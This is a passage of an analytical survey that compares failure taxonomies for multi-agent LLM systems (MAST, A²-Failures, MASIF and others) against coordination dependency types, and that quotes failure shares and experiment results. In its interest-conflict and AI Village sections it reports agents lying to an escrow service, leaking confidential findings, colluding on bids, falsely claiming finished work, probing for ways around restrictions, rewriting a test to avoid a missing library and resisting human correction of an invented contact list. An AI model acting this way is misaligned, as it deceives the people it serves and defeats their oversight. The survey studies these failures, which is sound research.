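The shares below come from the third version of the paper. The last column is an interpretation based on the definitions in its appendix.

| Mode | Share | Meaning | Closest dependency type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 11.8% | The agents break a requirement of the task | Task–subtask |
| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 1.5% | An agent steps outside its role | Shared resource (task assignment) |
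| 1.3 Step repetition | 15.7% | Agents needlessly redo finished steps | Usually none, sometimes common output |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Recent messages drop out of memory | Producer–consumer, transfer |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Agents carry on when they should stop | None directly |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | 2.2% | A dialogue restarts and loses its progress | Producer–consumer, transfer |
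| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete data | Producer–consumer, usability |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 7.4% | Agents drift away from the objective | Task–subtask |
| 2.4 Information withholding | 0.85% | An agent keeps important information to itself | Producer–consumer, transfer |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | 1.9% | An agent disregards what another told it | Producer–consumer |
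| 2.6 Reasoning–action mismatch | 13.2% | An agent's actions don't follow from its reasoning | Usually none, sometimes transfer |
| 3.1 Premature termination | 6.2% | The work ends before agents have exchanged all they need or met the objective | Precedence or task–subtask |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | Nobody properly checks the result | None directly; a mechanism is missing |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 9.1% | An agent checks the result badly | None directly; a mechanism fails |

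The first digit gives the category. System design issues make up about 44% of the total, inter-agent misalignment 32% and task verification 24%. The often-repeated figures of 42%, 37% and 21% come from an earlier version of the paper.

One run can have several labels, so shares that add up to 100% must be shares of all labels, not of runs. They are hard to reconcile with other counts in the paper. In 400 traces from open-weight models, the judge found ignored input 96 times. Even if the other 1,242 traces contained no cases, the dataset would need about 5,050 labels for those 96 to make up 1.9%. The shares may therefore come from a different selection or weighting of traces, which the paper doesn't explain.

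They also depend on the tasks. With AG2 and GPT-4o, the judge found 0.53 system design issues per trace on school mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems.

### Adding up the shares

| Group | Modes | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer–consumer | 1.4, 2.1, 2.2, 2.4, 2.5 | 2.8 + 2.2 + 6.8 + 0.85 + 1.9 | 14.6% |
| Task–subtask | 1.1, 2.3 | 11.8 + 7.4 | 19.2% |
| Precedence or task–subtask | 3.1 | 6.2 | 6.2% |
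| Task assignment | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Continuing too long | 1.5 | 12.4 | 12.4% |
| Checking | 3.2, 3.3 | 8.2 + 9.1 | 17.3% |
| One agent's conduct | 1.3, 2.6 | 15.7 + 13.2 | 28.9% |

The first four groups have a dependency type and account for about 41% of labels. Excluding premature termination, which could also be grouped with continuing too long as a problem of when to stop, lowers the figure to 35%. Adding continuing too long and checking to all four groups raises it to 71%. These totals were calculated for this comparison and do not appear in the paper, and several of the category placements they rely on are open to dispute.

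**Handoffs.** The five producer–consumer modes fit their type fairly well. When an agent loses its history, the result of an earlier step fails to reach a later one, which is a transfer failure even if the same agent does both steps. In one HyperAgent trace, an agent found that a software library was missing and rewrote its test to avoid it, but later went back to the missing library. Failing to ask for clarification is a usability failure when the unclear data come from another agent, but not when the user's request is unclear. Ignored input is the weakest fit because the message did arrive.

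The category name "inter-agent misalignment" is a poor guide to whether a failure lies between agents. Ishfaq and Melo (*ToMAS*, 2026) searched 242 traces with at least one label in this category for cases in which an agent acted without properly considering what a partner knew, believed or was supposed to do, and found only 39 clear ones. One is a usability failure, in which a MetaGPT coder wrote a time in hours and minutes in a field that accepts only an hour, and the tester then tested the schedule without checking the format.

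Ishfaq and Melo had set aside another 258 traces from AG2, where the agent's partner is a program that runs code and has no beliefs to misjudge. They required a clear question and answer about the partner and rejected traces with several plausible explanations, so the 39 cases are a low estimate of failures between agents. Two annotators agreed on 17 of 18 traces in a test of the criteria.

**Lost requirements and drift.** Modes 1.1 and 2.3 are task–subtask failures if the goal was lost when the orchestrator divided the task, but neither definition requires this. In the word game, the program broke a requirement that every ChatDev role had. In an AG2 trace labelled as derailment, the assistant correctly calculated that a man had spent $4,500 at a market, but then gave the amount he had left instead. Nobody had divided this problem into subtasks, and an agent working alone could have made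 the same mistake.

The cause of a failure isn't always clear from the trace. Ishfaq and Melo describe a ChatDev programmer agent that ignored a request for a command-line interface, possibly because of a framework setting for graphical design. They read 13 ChatDev traces and classified all of them as ambiguous, often because of this setting.

**Roles.** Disobeying a role belongs with task assignment, since the agent does work or makes decisions that the system assigned to another agent. This mode accounts for only 1.5% of labels, but it relates to one of the paper's best-known results, the gain of 9.4 percentage points from clearer roles in ChatDev. Cemri and colleagues link this gain to giving the chief executive the final say. However, the new prompts also instructed the tester to look for edge cases and not to settle for superficial ones, so the change in authority may not explain the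 whole gain. On HumanEval, the same prompts raised the success rate only from 89.6% to 90.3%.

Step repetition, the most common failure mode in MAST, is the hardest to place. It is more useful to count it as common output only when agents duplicate work because they don't know it is done. A strict reading of the theory would also include an agent repeating its own work, but an agent stuck in a loop usually has its finished steps in memory already, so the usual remedy, a shared record of completed work, would not help.

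In a trace from So and colleagues, a validator solved the problem again instead of checking another agent's answer. This is duplication between agents, but this one event was labeled as step repetition, no verification and ignored input.

The paper's example of a mismatch between reasoning and action is a transfer failure, although the name suggests a fault within one agent. In the example, the Pylint trace, the navigator drafted a fix but told the planner only where the faulty function was. Some of the 13.2% must therefore belong with handoffs, but it isn't possible to tell how much from the published shares.

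Many of MAST's failure modes don't require multiple agents. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) used MAST in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* to describe how single agents fail when they investigate computer outages, for instance by abandoning a plan or repeating a tool call.

The 41% is therefore a middle estimate. It falls to 16% if every lost requirement, drift and early ending was one agent's mistake, and rises to 70% if every repetition and mismatch involved a dependency. A more precise figure would require rereading the traces, because the labels don't show whether a failure involved a dependency.

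### Stopping and checking

Ending too early fits the dependency types better than carrying on too long. An agent that stops before it has received what it needs breaks a precedence requirement, as in Silo-Bench. If the work ends before the agents have met the objective, the subtasks don't achieve the goal. When agents carry on too long, their results may already achieve the goal, and the remedy is a better stopping rule. In one AG2 trace, for example, the assistant repeatedly explained that a problem lacked the information needed to solve it, but the program it was talking to kept sending the same request to continue.

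Checking is a coordination mechanism, not a dependency. A reviewer can check whether the next agent can use a piece of code, or whether the finished program meets the original request. Mode 3.2 therefore means the check was missing or incomplete, and mode 3.3 means an agent did it badly. Under the earlier labelling rule, the first badly managed dependency determines the failure's type, and the labeller notes a missed check separately.

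Often there is no such dependency. In another AG2 trace, the task was to find a pupil's one forgotten quiz score from the eight known scores and an average of 70. The assistant counted ten quizzes instead of nine, so it answered 130 instead of 60. The paper labels this as incomplete verification, but the original error was one agent's miscount.

An experiment with AG2 also suggests that checking does not require a second agent. Cemri and colleagues tested three versions of the system on 200 school mathematics problems, with six repetitions.

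| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Prompt with a section on checking one's own work | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Separate solver, coder and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The separate verifier made no significant difference with GPT-4, while both changes helped about equally with GPT-4o. The new prompts also included instructions on what to answer when a problem lacked necessary data, which may account for part of the gains. Even so, one agent with better instructions did at least as well as a team with a dedicated checker.

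Errors in checking also occur in successful runs. In MetaGPT, the judge found incomplete verification in 16.7% of successful runs and 5.6% of failed ones. Withheld information and unawareness of when to stop appeared almost exclusively in failed runs, so Cemri and colleagues consider them more serious. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 30 runs per system. If that is the sample size, withholding occurred in one failed run of ChatDev and one of MetaGPT, which is too few to show that it more often causes a run to fail.

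### Dependencies without a MAST mode

MAST has no mode for competition over a resource, for actions that should have been simultaneous but weren't, or for outputs that clash. Incompatible designs were the second most common symptom in CooperBench, but a MAST annotator who found two incompatible changes would have to choose an indirect label, such as information withholding or incorrect verification.

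The choice of frameworks probably explains much of this. ChatDev's agents work in pairs and take turns. MetaGPT passes work from one agent to the next, the AppWorld supervisor holds one conversation at a time, and the AG2 assistant alternates with a program. Agents that take turns can't use the same resource at once, and none of these systems needs two agents to act at the same time. ChatDev also has only one programmer, so it doesn't have two versions of the code to reconcile.

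HyperAgent is the main exception because its workers can run in parallel. The experts read HyperAgent traces when they developed MAST, but the system supplies only 30 of the 1,642 traces in the dataset, and in the published excerpts its agents answer each other in sequence. The experts stopped reading when they found no new modes, which shows that the list was complete for systems like these but doesn't show whether it covers teams that edit the same code in parallel.

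Taking turns can't be the whole explanation, since agents that never act at the same time can still exhaust a shared budget. Resource limits may leave little trace in a conversation, which is mainly what the annotators read. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test suite for multi-agent systems, mentions one framework that failed when its controlling computer's disk filled up. The paper lists resource mismanagement among MAST's system design issues, but none of the five modes in that category mentions resources.

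Ma and colleagues also say that the effects of parallel agents with overlapping roles, including contention, are still poorly understood. One could test the sampling explanation directly by applying MAST to runs such as those in CooperBench and counting the failures that fit none of its failure modes.

### MAST with newer models

Later studies have used MAST with newer but mostly small models. In one, So and colleagues applied it to 100 logs from their adapted teams, with GPT-oss-20B running the agents and GPT-oss-120B as judge. Six modes related to roles and connections made up 59.1% of the errors. This figure is not comparable with the 41% above, because it includes step repetition and comes from teams working outside the domain they had been adapted to.

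In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) give rates for all 14 MAST failure modes. They trained two Qwen3 models and one Gemma-3 model to exchange information. In the training task, each agent sees part of a table of ratings, and the team has to find the option with the highest total. A program calculates how much each shared rating raises the probability that teammates would assign to the right option, and rewards the agent that shared it accordingly. Agents also earn rewards for asking useful questions and for using what teammates tell them.

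The researchers then tested the models on other tasks and applied MAST to three of those tasks. They kept the original instructions for the judge but used GPT-5-mini instead of o1. The table shows the share of conversations with each label, averaged over the three models and three tasks.

| Mode | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| No or incomplete verification | 51.3% | 45.9% |
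| Reasoning–action mismatch | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| Fail to ask for clarification | 36.4% | 32.0% |
| Ignored other agent's input | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| Information withholding | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 18.5% | 22.4% |

The average conversation had 3.29 labels before training. Under the sorting above, 34% of all labels have a dependency type, or 61% if continuing too long and checking are included, somewhat below the original dataset's 41% and 71%. The mix is also quite different, with handoffs accounting for 28% of labels, nearly twice their share in the original dataset, and task–subtask failures for only 4%. Two of the three tasks divide facts among agents who have to share them, so more handoff errors are to be expected.

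Training improved some handoffs but had no visible effect on withheld information, although a direct count suggests that agents did share more. On HiddenBench, one of the three tasks, a program checked whether agents stated the facts that only they knew. The rate at which they did so rose from 68.5% to 74.3% for the larger Qwen3 model and also rose for the other two models.

In one example, four agents had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. Before training, two of them never mentioned facts that only they knew: one warehouse had lost its generator, and another was the only one with a full staff. The team unanimously chose a third warehouse, which had lost half its roof. After training, both agents stated their facts in the first round, and the team chose the right warehouse.

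The count measures transfer more directly than the MAST label does. It is crude, since it relies only on matching words, and it requires a task in which the researchers know which agent has which fact. But it can detect a change in what agents pass on that the judge's overall verdict may miss.

### Disagreement among judges

The kappa of 0.77 applies only to o1, so some of the differences between these studies may come from their judges. Ma and colleagues gave three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-oss-120B) the same final answers, correct answers and definitions of failure types. The judges' verdicts on whether a run had succeeded often matched, but their labels for the type of failure differed considerably. For example, when a system returned an apology that its tools couldn't answer the question, one judge labelled this an empty answer and another a factual error.

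The researchers used their own failure types and showed their judges much less than the full traces that MAST's judge receives, so this did not test MAST. Some of the errors follow directly from the missing information. A system can get stuck in a review loop and never deliver the right answer, even though the reviews contain it. A judge that isn't told how the run ended may count this as a success.

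Longer traces don't remove the ambiguity, because several MAST modes can describe the same event. Ma and colleagues repeatedly saw one agent find the correct answer and another reject it until time ran out. An annotator could reasonably call this ignored input, incorrect verification or step repetition. Classified by dependency, it is a producer–consumer failure in which the mechanism was suitable but badly carried out, because the second agent received a usable answer in time and checked it incorrectly. Nobody has measured whether annotators would agree on that description more often than on a MAST mode.

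## Comparison with other failure taxonomies

MAST describes agents that all work for the same user. When a shopper's agent buys from a merchant's agent, each has information and interests that the other can't see, and a good result for one may be bad for the other. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies how such agents fail and derives a taxonomy called A²-Failures. This taxonomy is a hard test for the dependency types, because asking what agents failed to coordinate seems to assume that they wanted to coordinate.

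### Agents with different owners

The study covers more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios. Each agent acts for an owner, a person or an organisation, and runs in its own container with private documents, credentials and instructions. Each agent has a directory of the others but can reach them only through messages. The agents are Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, running on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. In 374 scenarios all the owners want the same result, such as a legal memo that draws on several agents' files. The owners' interests partly conflict in 56 scenarios and are opposed in 58, for instance when a buyer and a seller negotiate a contract.

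A program first tagged events in the logs, such as requests still open when an agent finished. The researchers then derived categories using grounded theory, the method behind MAST, and checked important cases against the record of what each agent had done. They identified 20 failure modes in four categories: discovery and delegation, grounding and consistency, verification, and conduct and fidelity. The paper reports neither agreement between annotators nor a share for each mode, so it shows that these failures occur but not how often.

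Agents contacted each other mainly when the wording of the task prompted it. In the legal scenarios, the researchers varied whether the task named the agent that had a missing document. The lead agent tended to ask for the document when the task named that agent, but otherwise often continued without it. One lead reviewing a fee letter reported that a related commitment letter was unavailable, although an agent in its directory had it. But another lead noticed that four of its eight source documents were missing and asked a second agent for them, even though its task didn't name who had them.

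The researchers also found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One coordinator accepted quotations from match reports without opening any of the pages, and submitted its answer, which was correct, with the note "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions". The set-up partly explains the lack of checking, since agents can't open each other's private files, but they could have asked for the originals.

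Agents did check claims in other ways, such as by repeating calculations. One shopper's agent, which wanted eight tents, noticed that a public shipping board contradicted the merchant's claim of an 18-day wait for new stock. It asked for an explanation, received none and gave up, although the merchant had 40 tents. Checks worked better where the procedure required them. In one scenario, the first version of a file failed a required numerical test, and the agents released the file only after a later version passed.

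### The modes by type of dependency

The table sorts all 20 modes by the closest type. The sorting is an interpretation based on the paper's definitions and examples.

| Closest dependency type | A²-Failures modes |
|---|---|
| Producer–consumer, transfer | *Silent lead*: never contacts an agent that has needed material. *Wording-driven discovery*: contacts it only if the task names what it has. *Confident false missing*: reports a document as unavailable without asking for it. *Delegation without integration*: gets an answer but doesn't pass it on to where it is needed |
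| Producer–consumer, usability | *Misdirected request*: asks another agent to analyse material that only the asking agent has |
| Producer–consumer, precedence | *Filing with a request outstanding*: submits the result before a contacted agent has replied. *Temporal-validity failure*: acts on an approval outside the period in which it is valid |
| Shared resource (task assignment) | *Undiscovered capability*: wrongly concludes that it can't do something |
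| Task–subtask | *Scope distortion*: changes or drops a limit, such as a maximum price, when delegating |
| Common output | *Inconsistent cross-party record*: two agents file records that should match but don't |
| None directly; a check or record is missing or fails | *No re-check*, *Filing on unchecked corroboration*, *Detection without consequence*, *Undrawn conclusion*, *Lineage discontinuity* (nobody can trace an action back to its authorisation) |
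| None | *Asserted capability*: claims to have done something it didn't do. *Private state in the conversation*: reveals what its owner would keep private. *Instruction over evidence*: follows a private instruction after contrary evidence has arrived. *Collusion against the mechanism*. *Environment probing*: looks for a way around a restriction |

Ten of the 20 modes have a dependency type. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, seven of the 20 have no counterpart in MAST. Five of those seven have a dependency type, including inconsistent records and false reports of missing documents. The dependency types therefore apply better to agents with different owners than MAST's modes do.

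They also separate failures that A²-Failures groups together. Its discovery and delegation category includes silent leads, distorted limits and agents that misjudge their own abilities, and each needs a different repair. A silent lead has to send a message, while an agent that delegates a task has to pass on the price limit unchanged. In one scenario, an agent concluded that it had no web access because its built-in browsing tool was blocked. It could have fetched the page with a shell command, as another agent did, so the repair is a better test of what each agent can do.

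The clearest match is filing too early, which is the same precedence failure as in Silo-Bench and has the same remedy. In one legal scenario, the lead submitted its memo before the agent with the central expert report could deliver its assessment. The memo still scored 0.95 out of 1 because the score depended mostly on what the lead wrote. Leads of larger teams more often filed with a request outstanding.

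### Where interests conflict

Deception, leaks and collusion are harder to sort, because the agents may coordinate perfectly well while one of them harms an owner.

In a dispute over a $428 purchase, a seller's agent falsely told the escrow service that the delivery address matched the order. The service held the money instead of refunding the buyer. This is formally a usability failure because the service received a wrong value. An honest typing error would get the same label but need a different repair. A clarifying question, as in AgentAsk, can correct an honest error, but a dishonest seller can repeat the lie, so the escrow service needs evidence from the carrier.

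A leak is almost the reverse of a transfer failure. In a dispute over service outages, the vendor's agent revealed a confidential finding about the cause of one incident to justify refusing a credit. The information arrived on time and in a usable form, but the client's agent should never have had it. This would be a task–subtask failure if an orchestrator had left out the ban on disclosure when delegating, but the vendor's agent had the instruction and violated it. Both agents then filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome.

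Collusion can be good coordination. In a simulated car market, some instructions encouraged buyers to collude, and none of the models colluded without them. Two agents, running on Codex and Cursor, agreed that one would hold back its offers so the seller wouldn't see them competing. This was a sensible way to manage a shared-resource dependency, at the seller's expense. Agents running on Claude models refused to collude, and one called the plan bid rigging.

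Malone and Crowston count conflicting interests as part of coordination, and there is a good case for doing so. Bidding, one of their mechanisms for sharing resources, works among actors that each want the resource for themselves. In the auctions that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, sealed bids stopped deceptive buyers from gaining an advantage, because the highest authorised bid won regardless of what the agents had said.

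*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) discusses another example, GovSim, a simulation in which agents draw on a common resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably. The dependency is clearly a shared resource, and quotas are one possible mechanism for managing it.

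The claim is therefore right about the activities, but it isn't enough for classifying failures. Whether agents have managed a dependency well depends on the goal, and agents with different owners don't share one. The same act on the same kind of dependency can therefore be correct for one agent and wrong for another. A seller's agent is right to withhold its lowest acceptable price, but an agent whose job is to report the cause of a security incident is wrong to withhold it, even under a private instruction to do so.

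Shekkizhar and colleagues deal with this by judging each agent against its own owner's legitimate interests and the rules of the scenario. A dependency label could do the same if it also recorded whose interest the failure harmed or which rule it broke. It would then distinguish the lying seller from a careless one, although only the seller's private instructions or records could show which it was.

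### Shared blind spots and conformity

The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, looked at agents under a single organisation's control. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes, drawn from published research and illustrated with invented examples. Four of them have a fairly clear dependency type:

- A cascading reliability failure, in which one agent's mistake spreads to others, is a usability failure at each handoff.
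- A communication failure is also one of usability. In one example, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger. A public communications agent tells residents that power is back to normal, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
- Deficient theory of mind means that an agent doesn't take account of what others know or will do. In a retail example, one agent orders large stocks of games consoles because demand is rising, while another raises the price by 250% for the same reason. The order and the price have to fit together, so this is a common-output failure that nobody recognised.
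- Mixed motives arise when agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense. If they compete for something, it is a shared-resource failure. If their targets don't add up to the organisation's goal, it is a task–subtask failure.

The remaining two are hard to classify. One is what the report calls monoculture collapse. For example, five fraud-detection agents based on the same model all miss a new kind of fraud because the model misreads a certain phrase. No handoff has failed and no resource has run out. The agents share the model, but in Crowston's scheme, information that many activities can use at once creates no conflict, so there is nothing to manage.

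The agents lack independence. As in the earlier voting example, a majority adds little if its members make the same mistakes. Using different models may not help much. The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues cites a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Conformity bias, the other hard case, develops during a discussion. In the 2025 report's example, an agent on a marketing panel argues early for social media campaigns. The others agree, and none of the agents considers trade shows or business partnerships. This is nearly the opposite of the ignored announcements in CooperBench, since the agents rely too readily on each other's messages.

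Blind voting, which the 2026 report recommends, is one remedy that does fit the dependency types. It is a rule of precedence, because every agent has to answer before any of them sees the others' answers. The rule can prevent conformity in a vote, but it doesn't explain why agents give in to a majority, and it is of little use when agents have to work from each other's results.

In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The first error is a usability failure, but that label doesn't explain why the agents resisted correction. The agents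 ran on different models, so a shared blind spot doesn't fully explain it either.

In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues reclassify conformity and monoculture from failure modes to risk factors, which are conditions that make a failure more likely. They call the resulting failure "false consensus". This arrangement is also better for the dependency types, because an analyst can record a risk factor next to the type without forcing the factor into a type. The report sorts failures mainly by whether one organisation, several organisations under common rules, or nobody can control them.

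### Faults in agent software

Shah and colleagues sort faults by the part of the software that contains them. Their taxonomy has 34 fault types in four areas: reasoning and control, context and memory, tools and integration, and infrastructure. Only 6 of the 385 faults they sampled concern "system coordination". One of these was a bug in MetaGPT that mixed up the outputs of parallel responses.

Handoffs are nevertheless common in their data, though mostly between programs. The two most common root causes are both usability failures. In the first, at 28%, one component produces data in a form the next doesn't expect. The second, at 22%, is "dependency drift", in which a software library that a program needs (a "dependency" in this sense) has changed and no longer suits the program.

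The researchers asked 145 developers whether the taxonomy matched their experience, and 122 said it broadly did. Several wanted more on coordination between agents, including misread messages, circular dependencies between tasks, and malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent. One wrote that coordination caused bigger problems than individual tools did.

The taxonomy probably contains so little of this because of how its faults were sampled. They come from bug reports and accepted code changes, and an agent that misreads a message may leave no defect in the code to fix. The dependency types would help classify what the developers asked for. A misread message is a usability failure. A circle of tasks breaks precedence because each task needs another's result before it can start. Malicious instructions raise the problem of conflicting interests again.

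### Who was responsible, and when

Who&When, a dataset by Zhang and colleagues, labels each failed run with an agent and a step but does not categorize the failures. Developers can use these labels to decide where to look first, but two runs with the same agent and step can need different repairs.

Qi and colleagues list two later datasets that record more about each failure. AgentFail has 307 runs and also sorts root causes by whether they lie in an agent, the workflow or the platform. MP-Bench has 289 runs and allows more than one step to be responsible for a failure. Qi and colleagues criticise most attribution methods for still assuming that each failure has one cause.

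In the games console example, the large order and the price rise each made sense individually, and changing either could have prevented the loss. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the agent that acted first would be responsible, which explains little about what went wrong. A dependency label, by contrast, describes how the two decisions were related. The rule also gives each run a single outcome, but the settlement over service outages was a success by its score and a failure for the vendor. When agents have different owners, each owner would need a separate outcome.

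Looking only for the decisive step also leaves out errors that don't cause the team to fail. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, searched 1,828 runs for errors that did not seem to decide the outcome on their own. They found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. Their taxonomy has eight error types, such as failed tool use and hallucination, and six patterns for what happened next. The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in 34.6% of cases, and an orchestrator intervened in 9.8%. Another ordinary agent repaired it in only 1.4%.

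The last figure is consistent with the lack of checking in A²-Failures, but many of these runs, such as those from AG2, offered little opportunity for such repairs.

Huang and colleagues also reran some of the runs with an error corrected. In failed MetaGPT runs, 47.2% of cases then succeeded, compared with 1.0% when the run resumed unchanged. Some errors that had not seemed decisive were therefore decisive, at least by Zhang and colleagues' definition. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the corrections and may have contributed part of the solution itself, and three of the seven set-ups tested showed no clear gain.

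### The taxonomies side by side

The agreement figures in the table are not directly comparable, because some are kappas and others are plain percentages. The percentages for MASIF cover only errors that both annotators had accepted as real. Shah and colleagues report kappas for selecting and describing repositories, but none for classifying faults.

| Taxonomy | Sorts by | Evidence | Reported agreement | What it misses |
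|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Visible behaviour | 150 traces read by experts, 1,642 labelled by a model | Kappa 0.88; 0.79 on new systems | Contention, simultaneity, clashing outputs |
| A²-Failures, Shekkizhar and colleagues | The part of the interaction that breaks, judged for each owner | More than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios | None | Contention for computing resources; how often each mode occurs |
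| Six failure modes, Reid and colleagues | How failures arise between agents | Published research and invented examples | None | Frequencies; agents with different owners |
| Agent software faults, Shah and colleagues | Part of the software | 385 faults from 40 repositories | None for fault types | Most coordination between agents |
| AgentAsk | Error in a message | 824 logs | Fleiss' kappa 0.84 | Work that starts before a message exists |
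| CooperBench | Symptom and, separately, cause | Failed runs of paired coding agents | Experts confirmed 48 of 50 symptoms | Badly divided tasks, contention |
| Who&When, Zhang and colleagues | Responsible agent and step | 184 failed runs | No coefficient; experts unsure of 15–30% of their labels | The kind of failure; several joint causes |
| MASIF, Huang and colleagues | Local error and what happened to it | 1,828 successful and failed runs | 84.4% on error type, 89.1% on what happened next | What the agents had to coordinate |
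| Dependency types | What the activities needed from each other | Theory, applied here to published cases | Not measured | Conflicting interests, shared blind spots, conformity, one agent's own mistakes |

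## Whether the dependency type predicts failures and their repair

A good classification of failures should help developers predict where a system will fail and choose a repair that works. No published study appears to have tested whether the dependency types do both, but several have tested parts of the idea.

### When new information can undo a result

Ju makes the most precise prediction, which builds on the CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") from distributed computing. According to this theorem, separate processes can reach a correct result without coordinating if and only if their task is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to earlier results but never invalidate them.

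Suppose five agents each write a market report on one region, and a program collects the reports in one document. The fifth report doesn't make the first four wrong, so the task is monotonic. Now suppose two agents plan spending from a shared budget of 100. The first plans to spend 60, which is acceptable if nobody else has asked for money. If the second also asks for 60, the total is 120 and the first plan may have to be cut, so this task isn't monotonic.

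More formally, let *H* be the events of a run so far and Obs(*H*) the set of outcomes that are acceptable at that point. Write *H*₁ ⊑ *H*₂ if *H*₂ continues *H*₁, and *o* ≤ *o*′ if *o*′ keeps what is in *o* and possibly adds to it. The task is monotonic if, whenever *H*₁ ⊑ *H*₂,

for every *o* ∈ Obs(*H*₁) there is an *o*′ ∈ Obs(*H*₂) with *o* ≤ *o*′.

Ju uses this criterion to say how much coordination each of Malone and Crowston's four types needs.

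| Type of dependency | Monotonic? | Coordination needed for a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Task–subtask | Yes | None |
| Producer–consumer | Yes, if results arrive in the right order | Ordering only |
| Shared resource | No | Full coordination |
| Simultaneity | Often not | Often full coordination |

Ju's theorem concerns Thompson's categories, and the table follows from matching Malone and Crowston's types to those categories. The proof is short because Ju defines pooled work as work whose parts are each monotonic and can always be merged. Deciding whether a real task meets that definition is harder and remains a matter of judgement.

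The table has no row for common output, but one of Ju's worked examples suggests what it would contain. In it, several authors write chapters of a style guide that must use the same terms throughout. Ju classifies this as non-monotonic because whether one chapter is correct depends on what is in the others. The clashing code changes in CooperBench would get the same label.

### Ten tasks with and without coordination

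Ju tested the prediction on ten business tasks, each divided among three to five agents. In the coordinated runs, an orchestrator planned the assignments, passed results along, reviewed them and settled conflicts. In the uncoordinated runs, each agent saw only its own subtask and, if it came later in a sequence, the earlier results. A program then joined the outputs. Each model did each task ten times in both conditions. The table shows how often the uncoordinated result was valid.

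| Task | Ju's label | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, feature specifications, security audit | Monotonic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Marketing content | Monotonic | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Product review in stages | Ordering only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Support ticket escalation | Ordering only | 100% | 60% | 70% |
| Budget, software backlog, production schedule, headcount | Not monotonic | 0% | 0% | 0% |

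The four allocation tasks mostly succeeded with an orchestrator. The zero success rates are also reliable, because a program added up the amounts and confirmed all 120 failures. But Ju ran the models at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time, so the 120 runs are closer to 12 independent observations.

The criteria for success also differed between the groups. The security audit was valid if it contained four reports, each with a finding, a severity rating and a recommendation. The five budget requests had to total no more than $50 million. Agents working separately can easily meet a criterion like the audit's. Requiring the audit's recommendations to be compatible, for example, would have been stricter and might have lowered the scores.

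Ticket escalation is the exception among the tasks that should have been safe. Each level of support had to build on the previous level's work without contradicting it. Ju attributes the lower scores to differences in model capability, but that is hard to reconcile with the perfect score for GPT-4.1 mini, which is generally a weaker model than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 mini was also the judge and may have favoured its own outputs. Or the agents may have worked in the right order but passed on work that the next level couldn't use. This was the problem in the Django task described earlier, where agents waited for each other as planned and the code still failed.

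### The hidden limit and the assumed division

The uncoordinated agents may have failed the allocation tasks because they didn't know the limit. Each received only its own subtask, and Ju does not report whether the subtask description mentioned the joint total. Five agents that each ask for what their division needs cannot keep the sum below $50 million if none of them knows that figure. In that case the assignments were at fault, because the agents could meet the constraints of every subtask and still exceed the overall limit.

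A limit of $10 million for each division would have fixed this without any communication between the agents. Ju's sensitivity analysis supports this, since two allocation tasks became monotonic once the shared pool was divided in advance. Ju can still say that such a task needs no coordination, because Ju defines coordination as only mechanisms that order or synchronise the agents' actions, but for Malone and Crowston, dividing the budget is a way of coordinating. With fixed shares, however, a division that needs $14 million can't use what another leaves unspent.

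Two further conditions would have distinguished between the explanations. In one, the agents would know the total and the number of divisions but have no orchestrator. In the other, they would also have fixed shares. If the agents succeeded in both, the zeros would be weak evidence of a need to coordinate during the work.

The entry for task–subtask dependencies is weak because, as described earlier, it assumes that the task was divided correctly. The uncoordinated runs could not show an orchestrator's mistakes, because Ju wrote the subtask descriptions beforehand. The mapping is therefore a reasonable guide to where agents have to coordinate while they work, but not to where failures occur.

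### How much coordination could be avoided

Ju also estimates what a company would save by coordinating only the tasks that need it. Suppose there are *n* tasks, each costing 1 without coordination and *c* with it, and a fraction *f* of them needs coordination. Coordinating everything costs *nc*. Coordinating selectively costs *n*(1 − *f*) + *nfc*. The difference is *n*(1 − *f*)(*c* − 1), and dividing it by *nc* gives the avoidable share of the total:

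*T* = (1 − *f*)(*c* − 1) / *c*

To estimate *f*, Ju classified 65 workflows from a standard catalogue of business processes. Seventeen needed full coordination, and all of these allocated something limited, such as money, staff or stock. This gives *f* = 17/65 ≈ 0.26. In the simulations, coordinated runs used between 2.3 and 4.4 times as many tokens. With the lower figure,

*T* = 0.74 × 1.3 / 2.3 ≈ 0.42.

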